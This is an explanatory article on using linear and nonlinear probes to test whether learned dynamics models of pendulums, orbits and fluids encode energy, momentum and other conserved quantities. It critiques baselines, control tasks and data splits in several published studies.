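# Probing learned dynamics models for energy, momentum and other conserved quantities

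## Conserved quantities, learned simulators and probes

A learned dynamics model is a neural network that predicts later states of a physical system from earlier ones. Researchers train these networks on simulated or recorded motion, such as that of pendulums, planets or swirling gas, and use them mostly as fast substitutes for conventional simulation. They train the networks only to predict accurately, but many of the systems being modeled conserve certain quantities. For example, a frictionless pendulum conserves energy, and a planet circling a star conserves angular momentum. To test whether a network has learned to represent such a quantity, researchers usually fit a small regression, called a probe, that predicts the quantity from the network's internal activations.

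### States, trajectories and constants of motion

The state of a system is the set of variables that determines its future. A pendulum's state is its angle θ and its angular velocity ω. The angle alone is not enough, because a pendulum hanging straight down may be at rest or at the fastest point of its swing. If x is the list of state variables, the physics is a rule for how x changes over time, dx/dt = f(x). *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for fluids as well as orbits. A trajectory is the sequence of states that a system passes through from one starting point.

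A conserved quantity is a function H of the state that stays constant along every trajectory. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, write this as dH/dt = 0 for all states of the system. By the chain rule, dH/dt = ∇H·f, where f is the time derivative of the state, so H is conserved exactly when ∇H·f = 0 everywhere. The gradient ∇H points in the direction in which H rises fastest, and f points in the direction of motion. When the two are always perpendicular, the system stays on the contour line of H where it started.

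*The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) gives the energy of a pendulum with unit mass and length as H = ½ω² − g cos θ and its motion as dθ/dt = ω, dω/dt = −g sin θ. The gradient of H is (g sin θ, ω) and the direction of motion is (ω, −g sin θ). Their dot product is gω sin θ − gω sin θ = 0, so the energy stays constant as the pendulum moves.

When a force pulls a particle towards a fixed centre, the particle's angular momentum L = x·v_y − y·v_x stays constant. Its rate of change, x·a_y − y·a_x, is zero because the acceleration points along the line to the centre. If the force follows an inverse-square law, the energy ½|v|² − 1/r (in suitable units) also stays constant, so one system can have several conserved quantities. When bodies act only on one another, their total linear momentum P = Σ mᵢvᵢ stays constant because the forces within each pair cancel.

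*Beyond Unit-Circle Eigenvalues* (2026) points out that linear momentum is linear in the state, angular momentum is a product of state variables, and a potential energy proportional to 1/r is not even quadratic. If the masses are fixed, a linear regression on the raw velocities therefore gives linear momentum exactly, without a network. Energy is a harder and more interesting target for probing.

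Noether's theorem links each continuous symmetry of a physical system to a conserved quantity. Energy is conserved if the laws are the same at all times, momentum if they are the same in all places, and angular momentum if they are the same in all directions.

### What a fluid keeps and what it loses

The state of a fluid is a set of whole fields, such as density, pressure and velocity at every point. A simulation stores them on a grid, so the state becomes a very long list of numbers, and the candidates for conservation are totals over the domain. Enstrophy, the least familiar of them, is the integral of squared vorticity and measures how much the flow swirls. Which totals survive depends on what the fluid does. For a smooth flow in a domain whose opposite edges join up, with no outside force:

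| Total over the domain | Without viscosity or cooling | Effect of viscosity | Effect of cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, ∫ρ | constant | none | none |
| Momentum, ∫ρu | constant | none | none |
| Kinetic energy, ∫½ρu² | constant if incompressible | lowers it | indirect, through pressure |
| Enstrophy, ∫(vorticity)² | constant if incompressible and two-dimensional | lowers it in two dimensions | indirect, through pressure |
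| Internal (heat) energy | changes when the gas expands or contracts | raises it | lowers it |
| Kinetic plus internal energy | constant | none | lowers it |

Viscosity transfers momentum between parcels of fluid without changing the total, but it turns kinetic energy into heat. In an incompressible flow of unit density, the rate of loss is the viscosity times the enstrophy, so the more a fluid swirls, the faster it loses kinetic energy.

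Much of the probing literature does not clearly distinguish conserved quantities from other state variables. Liao and Cao treat the kinetic energy of a viscous flow as "approximately conserved", which is reasonable over one short step at low viscosity but wrong over a long run. Internò and colleagues describe their method as one for extracting conserved quantities, but their main fluid target is the internal energy of simulated gases, and in one of the simulations the gas radiates its energy away. In their orbital experiment, they also call speed and distance from the star "dynamic invariants", though both vary along an elliptical orbit. All of these quantities are determined by the current state but change over time. A network that encodes them has learned some physics, but not necessarily a conservation law.

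### The networks

The simplest learned dynamics model takes the full current state and returns the next one. Repeatedly feeding its output back in as input produces a predicted trajectory, or rollout. Liao and Cao's small networks, each with fewer than 100,000 parameters, are by default models of this kind, built as multilayer perceptrons (stacks of fully connected layers).

Other models receive a history of observations. A recurrent network, such as the gated recurrent unit (GRU) that Liao and Cao also trained, carries a memory from step to step, while a transformer processes a window of past observations at once. A model needs this history when a single observation does not give the full state. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated solar systems, giving it only the coordinates of the planets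 and the sun at regular intervals. The input does not include velocity, so the model must compare positions at different times to compute any quantity that depends on velocity, such as energy.

Models of fields use other designs. A U-Net shrinks the field through successive layers to a coarse summary and then expands it again, with side connections that carry the fine detail across. A neural operator learns a map from one function to another, so it can in principle handle the same field on grids of different resolution. The best-known type, the Fourier neural operator, does much of its computation on the waves that make up the field. According to *AOT-POT* (2026), these operators usually learn how a partial differential equation (PDE) advances a field by a time step, then apply that step repeatedly. Internò and colleagues probed U-Nets and Fourier neural operators trained only to predict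 the next state.

Developers pretrain some large models on many flows and then adapt them to particular ones. One such model is Poseidon (Herde, Raonić and colleagues, 2024), a transformer with the shrink-and-expand layout of a U-Net. It cuts the field into patches, passes information between patches inside shifting windows, and takes how far ahead to predict as an extra input. Moving a flow forward by one interval and then by another gives the same result as moving it by their sum, so any snapshot in a simulation can serve as the input for any later one, and a single run yields many training examples. The pretraining data came from the compressible Euler equations, which leave viscosity out, and the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations, which include it, so its training included both flows that lose kinetic energy to friction and flows that do not. Herde and colleagues report that, at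 the median over their tasks, Poseidon needs about 20 examples of a new task to match a Fourier neural operator trained on 1,024. The smallest version has about 21 million parameters, according to *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (2026), and the one that Liao and Cao probed has 158 million.

*Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026) cites the 2025 model Walrus alongside Poseidon. The Walrus paper is subtitled "A cross-domain foundation model for continuum dynamics". Continuum dynamics covers fluids and other matter that physicists treat as continuous fields.

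### How to fit a probe

Every layer of a network turns its input into a list of activations, and for a given input that list is the layer's hidden state. Fitting a linear probe takes four steps:

1. Run the trained network, with its weights frozen, on many states and record the hidden state h at one layer for each.
2. Compute the true value φ of the target quantity for the same states, which is easy when the data come from a simulator.
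3. Find the weights w and the constant b that make w·h + b as close as possible to φ in squared error, usually with a small penalty on large weights (ridge regression).
4. Score the result on states that the fit did not include.

The usual score is R², one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean. A perfect probe scores 1, one no better than guessing the mean scores 0, and one that does worse than the mean on new data can score below 0. Liao and Cao rescale each activation to a common spread, cross-validate over five splits of the data, and keep the layer with the best score. Internò and colleagues predict the quantity one time step later and report a correlation, which is more forgiving because it ignores errors of scale and offset. For fluids, they apply the same linear map to the hidden state at every grid cell and sum the results, so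 the probe has to find each cell's contribution to the total energy.

A linear probe can miss a quantity that the network encodes nonlinearly, and a nonlinear probe detects more of these quantities. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* (2026) fits two kinds of nonlinear probe to a frozen encoder to read off an angle and an angular velocity. One is a small network with two hidden layers. The other passes the encoder's output through 512 fixed random features and trains only a linear readout. But a nonlinear probe's success is harder to interpret, because the probe may compute energy from position and velocity even if the network does not. Internò and colleagues insist on linear probes for this reason.

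The model's weights must stay frozen while a probe is trained. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) trains planetary models with additional readouts for gravitational force, orbital energy and angular momentum, and the regression errors update the network as well as the readouts. That is a sensible way to teach a model physics, but it cannot show what the model would have learned from next-state prediction alone.

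### Readable, put there by training, used

Suppose a probe recovers a pendulum's energy from a network's hidden states with an R² of 0.99. Saying that the network "has learned energy" combines three claims that need separate evidence.

The regression shows that energy can be read from the hidden states, but this may not be a result of training. Much of the input survives into the hidden states of any network, even one with random weights, so a quantity that is easy to get from the input will also be easy to get from the hidden states. Ruling out this explanation requires comparisons, for instance with the same probe fitted to the network's input (a raw-input baseline).

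The regression also does not show that the network uses the encoded energy, meaning that changing the encoded value would change the prediction accordingly. Testing that requires an intervention such as a donor swap, which replaces a hidden state's value along the energy direction with the value from another input and then finishes the computation. Vafa and colleagues make the related objection that when several descriptions of the state are all readable, ordinary probes cannot show which one the model relies on.

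There is good reason to expect that some of the three claims will hold where others fail. The next state depends only on the current full state, and energy is a function of that state, so also knowing the energy does not help predict the next state. For a pendulum and a short time step Δt, the new angle is roughly θ + ωΔt and the new angular velocity roughly ω − g sin θ·Δt. Energy appears in neither expression. A network that fits them closely will still produce states of nearly constant energy, because a small prediction error e changes the energy H by only about ∇H·e. Near-constant energy over a few steps therefore follows from accurate prediction and is weak evidence about what the network represents.

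The argument is weaker for a model that receives a noisy or partial history. Such a model could combine many observations to estimate a quantity that never changes, then rely on that estimate, so representing energy explicitly might be worthwhile.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a model can predict accurately without learning the underlying law, as Kepler predicted planetary orbits without Newton's explanation for them. Their transformer predicted orbits accurately, even for solar systems absent from its training data. But when they trained it further on a small set of gravitational forces, the forces it produced implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed between samples of data. Internò and colleagues dispute this result, replying that the additional training damaged what the model had already encoded.

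### Networks that conserve energy by design

Ordinary networks have no mechanism that holds energy fixed, and their small errors add up over long rollouts. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, showed this with a frictionless mass on a spring, for which an ordinary network predicted a trajectory that spiralled inwards instead of closing on itself. They instead used a network that outputs a single number H for each position q and momentum p. Hamilton's equations then give the motion from the derivatives of H: dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q. Training adjusts H until these derivatives match the observed motion.

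H is now conserved automatically, because along any predicted trajectory dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0, apart from small numerical integration errors. *Learning partially observed systems with neural Hamiltonian ordinary differential equations* (2026) states that this holds for any differentiable H, including an untrained network with random weights. It adds that if H depends only on the distances between bodies, total linear momentum is also conserved (by Noether's theorem again, since shifting all the bodies together leaves the distances unchanged).

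A Hamiltonian network learns which function to conserve, and in Greydanus and colleagues' experiments that function closely resembled the true total energy up to a constant factor. The function stays constant because of the architecture, so its constancy is little evidence of what an ordinary next-state network learns. They also trained a Hamiltonian network on measurements from a real pendulum, which lost a little energy to friction, and the network's predictions still kept the energy roughly constant.

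## What a probe score can and cannot prove

One basic limit of probe scores follows from algebra alone: an accurate next-state network for a frictionless system always encodes the energy in some form. If all information must pass through a given layer to reach the output, the later layers compute the predicted next state from that layer's hidden state. The true next state has the same energy as the current one, so a probe could copy those later layers and apply the energy formula to their output to get the current energy. Its error would equal the error in the energy of the network's own predictions, which is small if the network is accurate. Any probe with enough capacity and data to approximate this computation will therefore succeed on any accurate model.

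Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, a paper about language models, that if a representation loses none of the information in its input, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. So when a large nonlinear probe recovers the energy from a dynamics model, the result mostly confirms that the model predicts well, which its developers already knew. This argument can fail for a layer that some information bypasses. For example, the coarsest layer of a U-Net may not determine the full state, because skip connections carry information around it.

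The simpler the probe that can read the energy, the more we learn from its success. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, so if it succeeds, the earlier layers have already done the nonlinear computation. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) uses a more flexible Taylor probe on small transformers trained on oscillating springs. This probe looks for a linear readout of some polynomial in the quantity, a₁I + a₂I² + …, rather than of the quantity I itself. If a network stored the amplitude of a swing, which grows as the square root of the energy, a linear probe would underrate how well the network encodes the energy, and a Taylor probe would do better.

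### Energy from four untrained units

In suitable units, a mass on a spring has energy H = (q² + p²)/2, where q is its position and p its momentum. Suppose we draw q and p independently and uniformly from [−1, 1].

A linear probe on the raw input predicts aq + bp + c. The best value of a is proportional to the covariance of q with the energy H, which is half the average of q³. That average is zero because q and −q are equally likely. The same goes for p, so the best linear probe gives both inputs zero weight and always predicts the mean energy, 1/3, which gives it an R² of 0.

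Now pass the input through four units that nobody has trained: ReLU(q), ReLU(−q), ReLU(p) and ReLU(−p), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The sum ReLU(q) + ReLU(−q) equals |q|, so a linear probe on these units can use |q| and |p|. Write u for |q|, which is uniform on [0, 1]. Then:

- Var(u) = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12
- Var(u²) = 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45
- Cov(u, u²) = 1/4 − (1/2)(1/3) = 1/12

With one predictor, R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the variances. For predicting q² from |q|, this is (1/12)² ÷ (1/12 × 4/45) = 45/48, or about 0.94. The difference ReLU(q) − ReLU(−q) equals q, which by symmetry doesn't improve the fit. The energy H is the average of q² and p², which are independent, so its best probe is (|q| + |p|)/2 − 1/6, also with an R² of 45/48.

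Four more untrained units with kinks at ±½, such as ReLU(q − ½) and ReLU(−q − ½), let the probe fit u² with two straight pieces instead of one. That raises R² to 255/256, about 0.996, although the units contain no information about springs. A network that has learned nothing can therefore score 0.94 or even 0.99, so showing that training made the energy readable requires running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

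The units in this example are hand-picked to line up with q and p, but enough random units also work. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, drew two variables uniformly from the same square and passed them through 256 fixed random cosine waves, then through a ReLU network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables with an R² near 1, as well as it did from a trained network. The older theory behind this is that if the target is a smooth enough function of the input, a sufficiently wide random layer allows a linear readout with as small an error as one likes.

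The theorem does not give the width required, so researchers have to measure the untrained baseline. Kutluozen and colleagues also probed DINOv3, an image model with 768 activations per hidden state, for the positions of objects in synthetic scenes. The pretrained model scored 0.88 and a randomly initialised copy 0.33, so training mattered here. But the 0.33 came from a fixed ridge penalty, which penalises the random copy more heavily because its activations vary less. When they tuned the penalty by cross-validation, the copy reached 0.66. Researchers who reuse the trained network's probe settings for the baseline will tend to overstate the effect of training.

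Untrained networks also do well in physical settings. *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.647 for reading direction from a trained encoder, compared with 0.547 from a random encoder and 0.25 for a random policy. The random encoder achieved about three quarters of the trained encoder's gain over the random policy.

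### What to compare a score with

A polynomial baseline is stricter than the raw-input baseline, because it adds squares and products of the inputs. It is exact for the energy of a spring and for angular momentum, and only approximate for the cosine in a pendulum's energy or the 1/r in a planet's. For the spring example:

| Linear probe fitted to | R² for energy |
|---|---|
| q and p | 0 |
| four untrained ReLU units | 0.94 |
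| eight untrained ReLU units | 0.996 |
| q, p, q², qp and p² | 1 |

A trained network with a score of 0.99 would look impressive beside the first row and ordinary beside the others.

The random-network baseline should differ from the trained network only in what training changed. *RigidBench* (2026), a test of rigid-body physics in video generators, applies this to one of them, Wan. Its random version keeps the token layout and the component that compresses the video, and resets only the main transformer's parameters. Wan generates video by removing noise in stages. At one stage, the random network encodes position almost as well as the trained ones, but at the others it is clearly worse. A comparison at a single stage could therefore have supported either the conclusion that training adds little or the conclusion that it clearly helps.

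A baseline also needs the same form as the probe. In the two-dimensional gas simulations that Internò and colleagues used, pressure is one of the input fields, and the internal energy of an ideal gas with an adiabatic index of 5/3 is 1.5 times the pressure summed over the domain. Their probe sums one linear map over the grid cells, so it could recover the energy exactly if fitted to the input. Their raw-input baseline was instead a regression on the flattened fields, with a separate weight for each of the 65,536 numbers in a 128 × 128 grid of four fields. That is much harder to fit from a handful of simulations, so its failure is weak evidence about what the network added.

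Low scores need controls as well, because the input may never have contained the quantity. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) fits readouts directly to the simulator's mechanical state and to the full-resolution images, both before and after pixel values are rounded. If a readout works on the mechanical state but fails on the images, the problem arose before the network. The same paper shows how a poorly chosen baseline can make a probe look better than it is. Guessing uniformly which of four quadrants a contact falls in gives 25% accuracy, but always choosing the most common quadrant gives 40.1%.

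Another approach is to reverse the regression, predicting the hidden state from the quantity and measuring the share of the hidden state's variance that the quantity explains. Kutluozen and colleagues call this reverse predictivity. In their simulation, two trained networks of width 1,024 both had a forward R² of 1.000, but the reverse scores were 0.99 for the network trained with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 for the one trained without it. Random networks levelled off near 0.2. In the spring example, the energy explains only 3/32 (about 0.09) of the variance of the four untrained units, although a forward probe on those units scores 0.94.

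Reverse scores are also limited, because a hidden state has to encode the system's whole state and a single number like energy can never account for most of it. Kutluozen and colleagues derive a ceiling on the score, which is 0.4 for the four units. Kantamneni and colleagues treat a high reverse score as weak causal evidence that a model uses the quantity. That seems generous, because the position q reaches the ceiling in the spring example even though there are no later layers that could use it.

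### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The easiest control is to shuffle the labels, so that each training state is paired with another state's energy, and refit the probe. *RigidBench* permutes the training labels once and leaves the validation and test labels unchanged. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) trains its control probe on the true simulator state, instead of a network's features, with shuffled targets. It then reports every model's probe error relative to the control probe's error.

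Passing the shuffled-label control rules out bugs and gross overfitting, but little else. A linear probe with a few dozen weights cannot fit thousands of unrelated numbers, so it will score near zero on shuffled labels almost regardless of what its real score means. A probe on the four untrained units, for example, would score about 0 on shuffled labels and still score 0.94 on the real ones.

Hewitt and Liang designed a harder test, the control task, and applied it to part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The control task gives each distinct word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The tags are unrelated to language, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe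 with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was slightly more accurate on the real task but had far more capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the control score to 80.6% and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. The usual remedy is dropout, which switches off random units during training, but it did not reliably help.

Selectivity can also distinguish networks with nearly equal probe accuracy. A linear probe had 96.3% accuracy on an untrained recurrent network that ran on ELMo's word embeddings and 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer, so the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising words.

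Control tasks have drawn objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves them by returning the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy falls substantially on a randomly initialised model, so it depends on the representation as well as on the probe's capacity. Both objections also apply to physics, where trajectories take the place of words.

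### Why whole trajectories must stay together

A conserved quantity has one value per trajectory. If a researcher simulates 50 pendulum swings of 200 time steps each and randomly assigns 80% of the 10,000 states to training, every swing contributes about 160 states to the training set and 40 to the test set. A probe that looks up each test state's nearest neighbour in the training set will usually find the same swing and return the correct energy. It would do equally well if the researcher replaced each swing's energy with a random number, which is a control task with trajectories in place of words.

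If the researcher instead holds out 10 entire swings, the lookup fails on random numbers. It guesses an unrelated number with the same spread as the correct ones, so its squared error is twice that of guessing the mean and its R² is about −1. The lookup still works on true energies, because they vary smoothly from one swing to the next. Splitting by trajectory therefore distinguishes a probe that has learned a function of the state from one that has memorized a number for each swing.

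Linear probes are less prone to learning an arbitrary number for each trajectory, but they can do it only if some directions in the hidden state stay constant along a trajectory and differ between trajectories. Models that receive the masses of the bodies have such directions, and transformers with a long history may too. In these cases, the sample size that matters is the number of trajectories. The 40 training swings contain 8,000 states but only 40 energies, fewer than the 64 weights of a linear probe on a 64-unit layer.

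Papers differ in how they split data to train and test probes. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* splits by episode, *RigidBench* keeps all rows from one video in the same split, and *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) uses grouped cross-validation, which keeps related samples in one fold. Liao and Cao do not say whether their cross-validation folds keep trajectories whole, and they describe no untrained baseline. Internò and colleagues test on separate simulations with unseen parameters, which prevents leakage from related samples appearing in both training and test data. However, their fluid probes had only 9, 3 and 74 training simulations for the three systems.

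Test data can also leak in through the choice of layer. Internò and colleagues chose the layer for their orbital probe using its scores on the 50 out-of-distribution test sets. The maximum of several noisy scores is biased upwards, so the chosen layer's score on those test sets will be somewhat too high. Choosing the layer on a separate validation set avoids this.

### Fixed masses and narrow ranges

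If all bodies have the same mass, momentum is just velocity times a constant, so no probe can tell which of the two a network encodes. Liao and Cao set masses to 1 in their mechanical systems. According to Internò and colleagues, the star's mass is also always 1 in the data that Vafa and colleagues used for further training, so a force formula that omits the star's mass fits those data as well as one that includes it.

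How much fixed masses inflate a probe's score depends on how widely the masses would otherwise vary. Suppose a single body has a random mass m and a velocity v that is independent of m and averages zero. The best linear prediction of the momentum mv from the input is then the average mass times v. Its R² is the squared mean of m divided by the mean of m². With a fixed mass, R² is 1. With masses uniform between 1 and 3, it is 12/13, or about 0.92, which is still high. With masses spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, it drops to 0.43.

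When the test data cover only a narrow range of energies, a probe can score well with a formula that is too simple. For swings of up to 10°, a pendulum's potential energy, which is proportional to 1 − cos θ, differs from the spring formula θ²/2 by at most about 0.25%, so a probe that has learned only the spring formula will appear to have learned the pendulum's energy. At 170°, θ²/2 is too high by a factor of 2.2.

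A narrow range of energies can also make percentage errors misleadingly small, and Internò and colleagues report these errors along with correlations. If the energies are spread evenly between 0.95 and 1.05, a probe that always answers 1 has an average error of about 2.5%, even though its answer carries no information about the energy. R² avoids this problem because it compares the probe with guessing the mean. For the same absolute error, a narrower range lowers R².

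### Does accurate prediction make a quantity readable?

Internò and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect that good predictors have linearly readable physics. They consider networks that predict a change and add it to the current state, x̂(t+1) = x(t) + g(h), where h is the hidden state and g stands for the remaining layers, with g(0) = 0. For a quantity s, with Δs its change over one step, they derive a bound for a probe with a single fixed weight matrix W:

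average of |Wh − Δs|² ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + terms of order Δt⁴

Here ε is the network's mean squared prediction error, Var(x) is the spread of the states, and K is the curvature of s, the fastest rate at which its gradient changes between states. K is zero for linear momentum with fixed masses and positive for energy. C₁ and C₂ are constants.

The derivation has four steps:

1. Over a short time step, Δs is approximately ∇s·Δx, with a remainder that the curvature limits.
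2. Near h = 0 the remaining layers act approximately as a matrix J, so Jh approximates the true change Δx.
3. The probe takes the average gradient μ over all states and uses W = μᵀJ.
4. The probe's error then has one part from using the average gradient instead of the local one, which grows with K, and one part from the network's own error, which grows with ε.

Step 2 has a gap because a low ε guarantees that g(h) is close to Δx, but Jh is close to Δx only if the remaining layers are nearly linear over the hidden states that occur. Near-linearity is a reasonable assumption for a probe just before the output but a doubtful one for a probe in the middle of a deep network. The bound is also loose for a curved quantity. Shortening the time step does not make the guarantee more useful, because the bound's curvature term and the error of always guessing that s does not change both shrink with the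 square of the step.

The bound has a more serious problem for conserved quantities. It limits the error on Δs, which is zero for these quantities, so a probe with W = 0 has no error on any network, trained or untrained. The derivation produces this probe in the spring example, because the gradient of H is (q, p), its average over the square is (0, 0), and so W = μᵀJ = 0. This probe predicts the change in energy perfectly, but its R² for the energy itself is 0, even with a constant added.

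The rest of the derivation does not concern the value of s, and a falling ball shows why that matters. The ball's state is its height y and velocity v. Over one step, the velocity changes by −gΔt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the height changes by vΔt − ½g(Δt)². A network that adds a predicted change to its input can be perfectly accurate with a hidden state that contains only these two changes, neither of which depends on y. The height has zero curvature, so its change satisfies the bound with no error, but no probe could read the height itself from that hidden state. A probe could read only the ½v² term of the energy ½v² + gy.

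Internò and colleagues write that they probe the change Δs, but their experiments fit probes to the value one step later. The bound therefore does not predict their finding that fluid probes did well on networks with low prediction error and failed on a system where every network predicted badly. That finding needs its own explanation. The internal energy of a radiating gas changes over time, so the bound is not trivial for that quantity, but it limits only the error in the energy lost per step, not the error in the total internal energy.

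A bound on the value would need a further assumption, for instance that some linear map of h recovers the full state. The same kind of expansion, taken around the average state, then has an error of at most half the curvature times the squared distance from that average. For the spring, even with perfect recovery of q and p, this gives a bound of 7/45 on the average squared error. The variance of the energy is only 2/45, so always guessing the mean guarantees a smaller error than this bound does.

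## Probes of networks trained on mechanical systems

Small mechanical systems are the easiest place to look for a readable conserved quantity, because physicists have an exact formula for it and a network trains in minutes. Liao and Cao trained roughly a hundred such networks. They simulated each system in steps of 0.02 time units, trained the networks to convergence, froze the weights and fitted linear probes. These are their scores:

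| System | Network | Quantity | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | multilayer perceptron | energy | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | GRU | energy | 0.98 |
| Pendulum | transformer | energy | 0.98 |
| LC circuit | multilayer perceptron | energy | 0.99 |
| Central force | multilayer perceptron | angular momentum | 0.99 |
| Kepler orbit | multilayer perceptron | angular momentum | 0.99 |
| Kepler orbit | multilayer perceptron | energy | 0.80 |
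| Two bodies on a spring | multilayer perceptron | linear momentum | 0.98 |

An LC circuit is a coil and a capacitor joined in a loop. Charge flows back and forth around the loop the way a mass bounces on a spring.

### What the scores would be without training

Liao and Cao do not report probe results for an untrained network or for the raw inputs. Their two controls, a probe fitted to shuffled labels and a random direction in the hidden state, are for their swap experiments and do not test whether training made the energy readable. For some of the systems, though, one can estimate how well a probe would score on a few untrained units.

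The circuit's energy is ½Li² + q²/2C, where q is the charge, i the current, and L and C are constants. Apart from the constants, this is the energy of the spring in the previous section. For states spread uniformly, a linear probe on four untrained units would therefore recover the energy with an R² of 0.94, and a probe on eight with 0.996, compared with the published 0.99. The circuit's next state is an exact linear function of its current state, so predicting it takes no nonlinear computation. If a linear probe can read the energy from a next-state network here, the activation functions make this possible by transforming the inputs nonlinearly, which they do with or without training.

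The pendulum's potential energy is proportional to −cos θ. Suppose θ is uniform over the full circle and the probe can use only |θ|, which two untrained ReLU units supply. The variance of |θ| is π²/12, the variance of cos θ is 1/2, and their covariance is −2/π, so R² = (4/π²) ÷ (π²/24) = 96/π⁴, or about 0.986. For the kinetic term ½ω², a probe on |ω| has an R² of 0.94, as before. A probe on four untrained units would therefore predict the total energy with an R² between 0.94 and 0.99, and a few more units would close most of the remaining gap to 1.00.

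Angular momentum x·v_y − y·v_x is harder to read with a linear probe, because the probe can't compute a product of two variables from units that each depend on only one. But an untrained layer normally mixes its inputs. A linear probe can read x·v_y with an R² of 0.96 from units that compute |x + v_y| and |x − v_y|, when both variables are uniform on [−1, 1]. A linear probe on the raw velocities gives linear momentum exactly, so the score of 0.98 means that the hidden layer has made linear momentum slightly harder to read.

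Liao and Cao ran one experiment that partly stands in for the raw-input baseline. A probe for energy on a two-unit bottleneck layer in a pendulum network had an R² of only about 0.003. They conclude that the layer stores the state, which seems right, since a linear probe on θ and ω would also score near 0 for swings symmetric about the vertical. So energy is linearly readable from the wider hidden layers but not from the input. It is unclear how much of this comes from training and how much from having more nonlinear units. In a width sweep on a pendulum network with an energy-predicting head, R² rose from 0.69 with four hidden units to 0.97 with eight, then levelled off at 0.98. Random units would probably show a similar rise.

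### The low score for orbital energy

Only the Kepler energy scores clearly below 1 in the table. A planet moving around a fixed centre under an inverse-square force is not a chaotic system, though Liao and Cao describe it as one. Its bound orbits are closed ellipses, and two that start close together drift apart slowly. A likelier cause than chaos is the energy's −1/r term, which falls steeply near the centre, where the training data may contain few states. The "central force" system obeys the same inverse-square law, so the table's two scores for angular momentum come from the same physics.

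A baseline would also be most informative in this case. Neither squares and products of the inputs nor a handful of ReLU units can reproduce 1/r exactly, so an untrained network might score well below 0.80. Such a gap would be better evidence of learning than any of the scores near 1.

The GRU and the transformer received a window of past observations, and Liao and Cao argue that these models had to reconstruct the energy across the window. That would be true if the window held only angles, but their definitions suggest that it held full states. In that case, the last state determines the energy and the earlier states add no information about it.

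Liao and Cao trained some networks to predict the next state and others to output the conserved quantity, and it is also not always clear which kind produced a score. The pendulum's 1.00 comes from a next-state network. For a vibrating wave, the 0.99 in their summary comes from a network trained to output the energy, and the next-state network reached only 0.13. They do not make clear which kind produced the scores for the circuit and the orbits. Their main claim, that next-state networks don't use the energy that probes can read, rests on the swaps and does not need the missing baselines.

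### A probe for gravity in an orbit transformer

Internò and colleagues probed a much larger model, the 109-million-parameter transformer design that Vafa and colleagues had trained on simulated solar systems. It learned from 10 million trajectories to predict positions. They probed it for the gravitational force on the planet, whose size is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and star and r is the distance between them. The force changes along any noncircular orbit, so it is a state variable but not a conserved quantity.

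They fitted a ridge regression on 10,000 trajectories, using the 768 activations that enter one block of the transformer, and tested it on 50 out-of-distribution sets with properties such as the star's mass or the starting velocity outside the training range. They also tried several other ways of getting the force out of the model:

| Readout | Correlation with true force | Average percentage error |
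|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Nonlinear probe on the frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Separate linear probe for each time step | 0.96 | 12.1% |
| Retraining the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most about 0.83, so the linear probe captures most of the variance in the force but leaves at least about 17% unexplained.

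The best layer was "blocks.9", the tenth block, since numbering starts at zero. A nonlinear probe did better than a linear one in the early blocks, but the difference shrank with depth until the two were about equal at the tenth block, as one would expect if successive layers gradually compute the force from the positions. An untrained network would be unlikely to improve steadily through nine blocks, so the depth profile is better evidence of learning than the top score alone. It is still indirect evidence, because Internò and colleagues did not probe a randomly initialised copy. The gap between 0.45 and 0.91 combines the effect of training with the effect of using any nonlinear network, since a linear regression on coordinates cannot compute 1/r².

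The target is a little unclear, because Internò and colleagues describe it as the force vector but extract formulas only for its magnitude. The magnitude is harder to predict than the direction. Gravity points from the planet to the star, and the input contains both positions, but the magnitude depends on the masses, which the model has to infer from the motion.

They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula, to describe the probe's output. They emphasise a formula that adds 0.1/r² to a remainder built from sines, and interpret it as recovering the inverse-square law. But in the two simpler formulas they list, attraction increases with distance. One is 1/(1/r + 1.16), which rises from 0 near the star towards 0.86 far away. The other is made of nested sines and grows until r is about 22. The search has therefore not recovered Newton's law in any strong sense,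 and the probe's correlation on unseen systems is the more convincing result.

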